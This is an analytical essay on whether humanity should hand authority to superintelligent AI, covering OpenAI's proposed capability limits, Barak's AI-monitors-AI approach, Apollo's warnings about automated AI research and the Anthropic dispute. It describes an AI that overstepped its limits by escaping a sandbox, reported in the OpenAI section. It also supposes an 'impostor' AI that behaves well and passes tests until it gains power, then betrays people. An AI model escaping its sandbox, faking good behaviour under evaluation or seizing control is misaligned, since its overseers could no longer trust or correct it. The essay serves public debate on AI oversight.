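Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be an impostor that behaves well until it has power, and they have a test that a trustworthy AI always passes. If an impostor passes nine times in ten, a pass raises their confidence that the AI is trustworthy from 50 to only about 53 per cent. If the test catches half of all impostors, a pass raises it to 67 per cent. Passing ten such tests would raise it to 99.9 per cent, but only if the tests were independent. An impostor that recognises one test will probably recognise the others, and in that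 case ten passes should raise confidence little more than one does.

A long record of good work has a similar weakness. If an AI makes 3,000 independent decisions without a single betrayal, people can be 95 per cent confident that it betrays them less than about once in 1,000 decisions. This assumes that the next decision resembles the earlier ones. People could have switched the AI off during all 3,000. A final handover removes that threat, so the record is least informative about that decision.

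Researchers might check an AI's motives more reliably by learning to read its goals from its internal workings, or by getting other AI systems to help. Success would greatly strengthen both the case for handing over control and the case against it, because people who could verify an AI's motives that well could also keep it as an adviser and dismiss it at any time. They would get most of its services without giving up the final say.

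### Ball's alternative and OpenAI's limits

Ball told his Harvard audience that he despised the silent consensus and rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy". According to The Harvard Crimson, his evidence came from the labour market. Someone who shared the consensus five or ten years ago and heard what today's AI can do would probably have expected far more unemployment, and far more disempowerment generally, than there is.

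That is a fair point against people who expected a fast collapse. It is weaker evidence about authority, because people can keep their jobs after they stop making the decisions in them. Ball also admitted that he could be wrong. He said that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competition, many of the basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

Ball thinks the industry lacks a positive vision for institutions, and his team at OpenAI exists to look for one. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) asks how a free society should be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency. It opens with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" are enough to hold back power. Ball objects to handover and has a research programme, but he does not yet have an alternative.

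On 30 November OpenAI made its own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman. The paper gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI's pledge that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI wants every leading lab to make the same commitment.

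They propose that AI labs agree on limits, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers be required to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. They think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

To measure progress, they suggest perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each point. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower scores. A limit would therefore be a score that models may not go below.

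Developers can calculate perplexity quickly and use it to compare models on the same text. But a model can become much more powerful without predicting text any better, for example through training in how to act, better tools, or thousands of copies working together. A limit on intelligence also doesn't limit authority, and no proposed perplexity limit would have ruled out MiDAS, Michigan's benefits program.

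Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs were following the rules, or what would happen to a lab that broke them. These are large omissions, but Downes's verdict is a little harsh, since OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. The company has shown that it will sometimes stop, but it hasn't yet agreed to let anyone else decide when it should.

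### Is there a stable alternative?

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks opponents of handover are avoiding the main difficulty. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he writes that every other arrangement he has seen for a world with superintelligence is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. Most AI companies know that people don't want a handover, he says, but they have nothing better to offer, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope somebody will figure it out.

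The instability comes from the kind of competition Critch described. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and who observes that opposing handoff in principle is easy, but that organisations which bet on AI have done best for decades and keep giving more of themselves to it.

The best answer comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who would use AI to monitor and control AI, and keep the aligned systems ahead of the misaligned ones. The aligned systems would use their lead to improve the world's defences, so that a misaligned system would need more and more capability to do catastrophic damage. People would have to keep the strongest misaligned system too weak to endanger the world, but wouldn't have to make every AI safe.

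Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger level is 100 and the strongest misaligned system is at 80. If better defences raise the danger level by 10 a year and the strongest misaligned system improves by 15, it will reach the danger level in four years. A cap of 10 a year on its improvement would keep it from ever getting there. Barak accepts that on the current path people will fail and quickly lose control. His approach needs a cap on the rate of progress, and according to Mowshowitz he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

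Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type but also a perfect illustration of his complaint, because it amounts to improving today's methods a bit at a time and hoping that works. That is a reasonable criticism of the missing cap. But refusing to build superintelligence has the same gap, since someone would also have to stop every developer in every country, and for longer. The two positions are similar because a cap on progress also means not building some systems for some time, and anyone who could enforce a permanent ban could enforce Barak's cap.

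An arrangement also doesn't have to be permanent to be worth having. Shulman gives the example of nuclear war, which rival powers have avoided for decades without a permanent solution. Parekh expects billions of AI systems to work for eight billion people, with no single ruler. That might spread power more widely than a handover would, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz, because competition among the AI systems could still push people aside without anyone deciding on it.

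### Handing AI research to AI

A more limited handover could come first, inside the companies. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has warned about the risks of "handoff" at leading AI companies. Apollo wants governments to quickly get a much better view of what is happening, through reports on how much of the relevant work the companies have automated.

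Building AI matters more than most work because it shapes all later systems. If AI systems choose the experiments, write the training data and judge the results, they influence their successors' goals. People could then keep every seat in parliament and still have lost much of their say over the systems that parliament depends on. A company can also hand this work to AI without asking anybody, since to outsiders it looks like a change in how the company organises its research. Reports of the kind Apollo wants would let governments know that a handoff was under way while people could still object, though they wouldn't stop it.

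### The dispute over Anthropic

On 25 November, Axios published Mills's report, in which unnamed people familiar with discussions at Anthropic said some employees agreed that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Some readers took this to be the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often publicly advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

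Mills also collected Amodei's remarks. In February Amodei said people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to humans. In an essay that year he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

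An Anthropic slide that came out in a lawsuit described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023, doubts that it went through full corporate approval, and notes that the words weren't Amodei's.

Amodei replied the same day. As Castro reports, he called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, and said that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He also complained that the report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its reporting.

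Amodei's distinction is useful and resembles the one between delegating a task and delegating authority. It is harder to apply when a task involves choosing between people. An AI that sends the nearest ambulance is completing a task. If there are too few ambulances and the AI works out its own rule for who should wait, it is partly governing, even if the contract calls it a task. The distinction would be easier to maintain if people wrote the rule and could change it. Amodei's imagined economy, in which AI systems decide what to reward, clearly looks like governing, though he described it as a possibility and did not propose it.

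Connor Williams doesn't believe the denial. He thinks Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Based on a 2025 interview, Parekh counts one of those leaders, co-founder Tom Brown, among the people who expect a handoff, though that doesn't mean Brown wants one. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who joined Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the silent consensus. Mowshowitz, who is generally hard on the AI companies, found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements and called the Axios framing uncharitable at best.

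There is decent evidence that some people at Anthropic expect a handover and that some of them would welcome it, although outsiders can't check what the unnamed sources said. A denial by the chief executive doesn't settle what his employees believe. There is little evidence that the company plans to put an AI in charge of society, and employees' beliefs don't prove that the chief executive intends to do so.

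Anthropic's rivals had a commercial reason to emphasize how they differed from it. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a handover of society to AI, and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Neither named Anthropic. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they used phrases like "human control" without substantially changing what they built. He has a point, because OpenAI and Meta also sell agents that do more and more on their own. But the charge applies to Anthropic too. Amodei said that deployment might have to slow or stop if automation threatened severe job losses, or if AI was building its successors without adequate human supervision. Anthropic would be among the first companies to face that decision, which would test whether he meant it.
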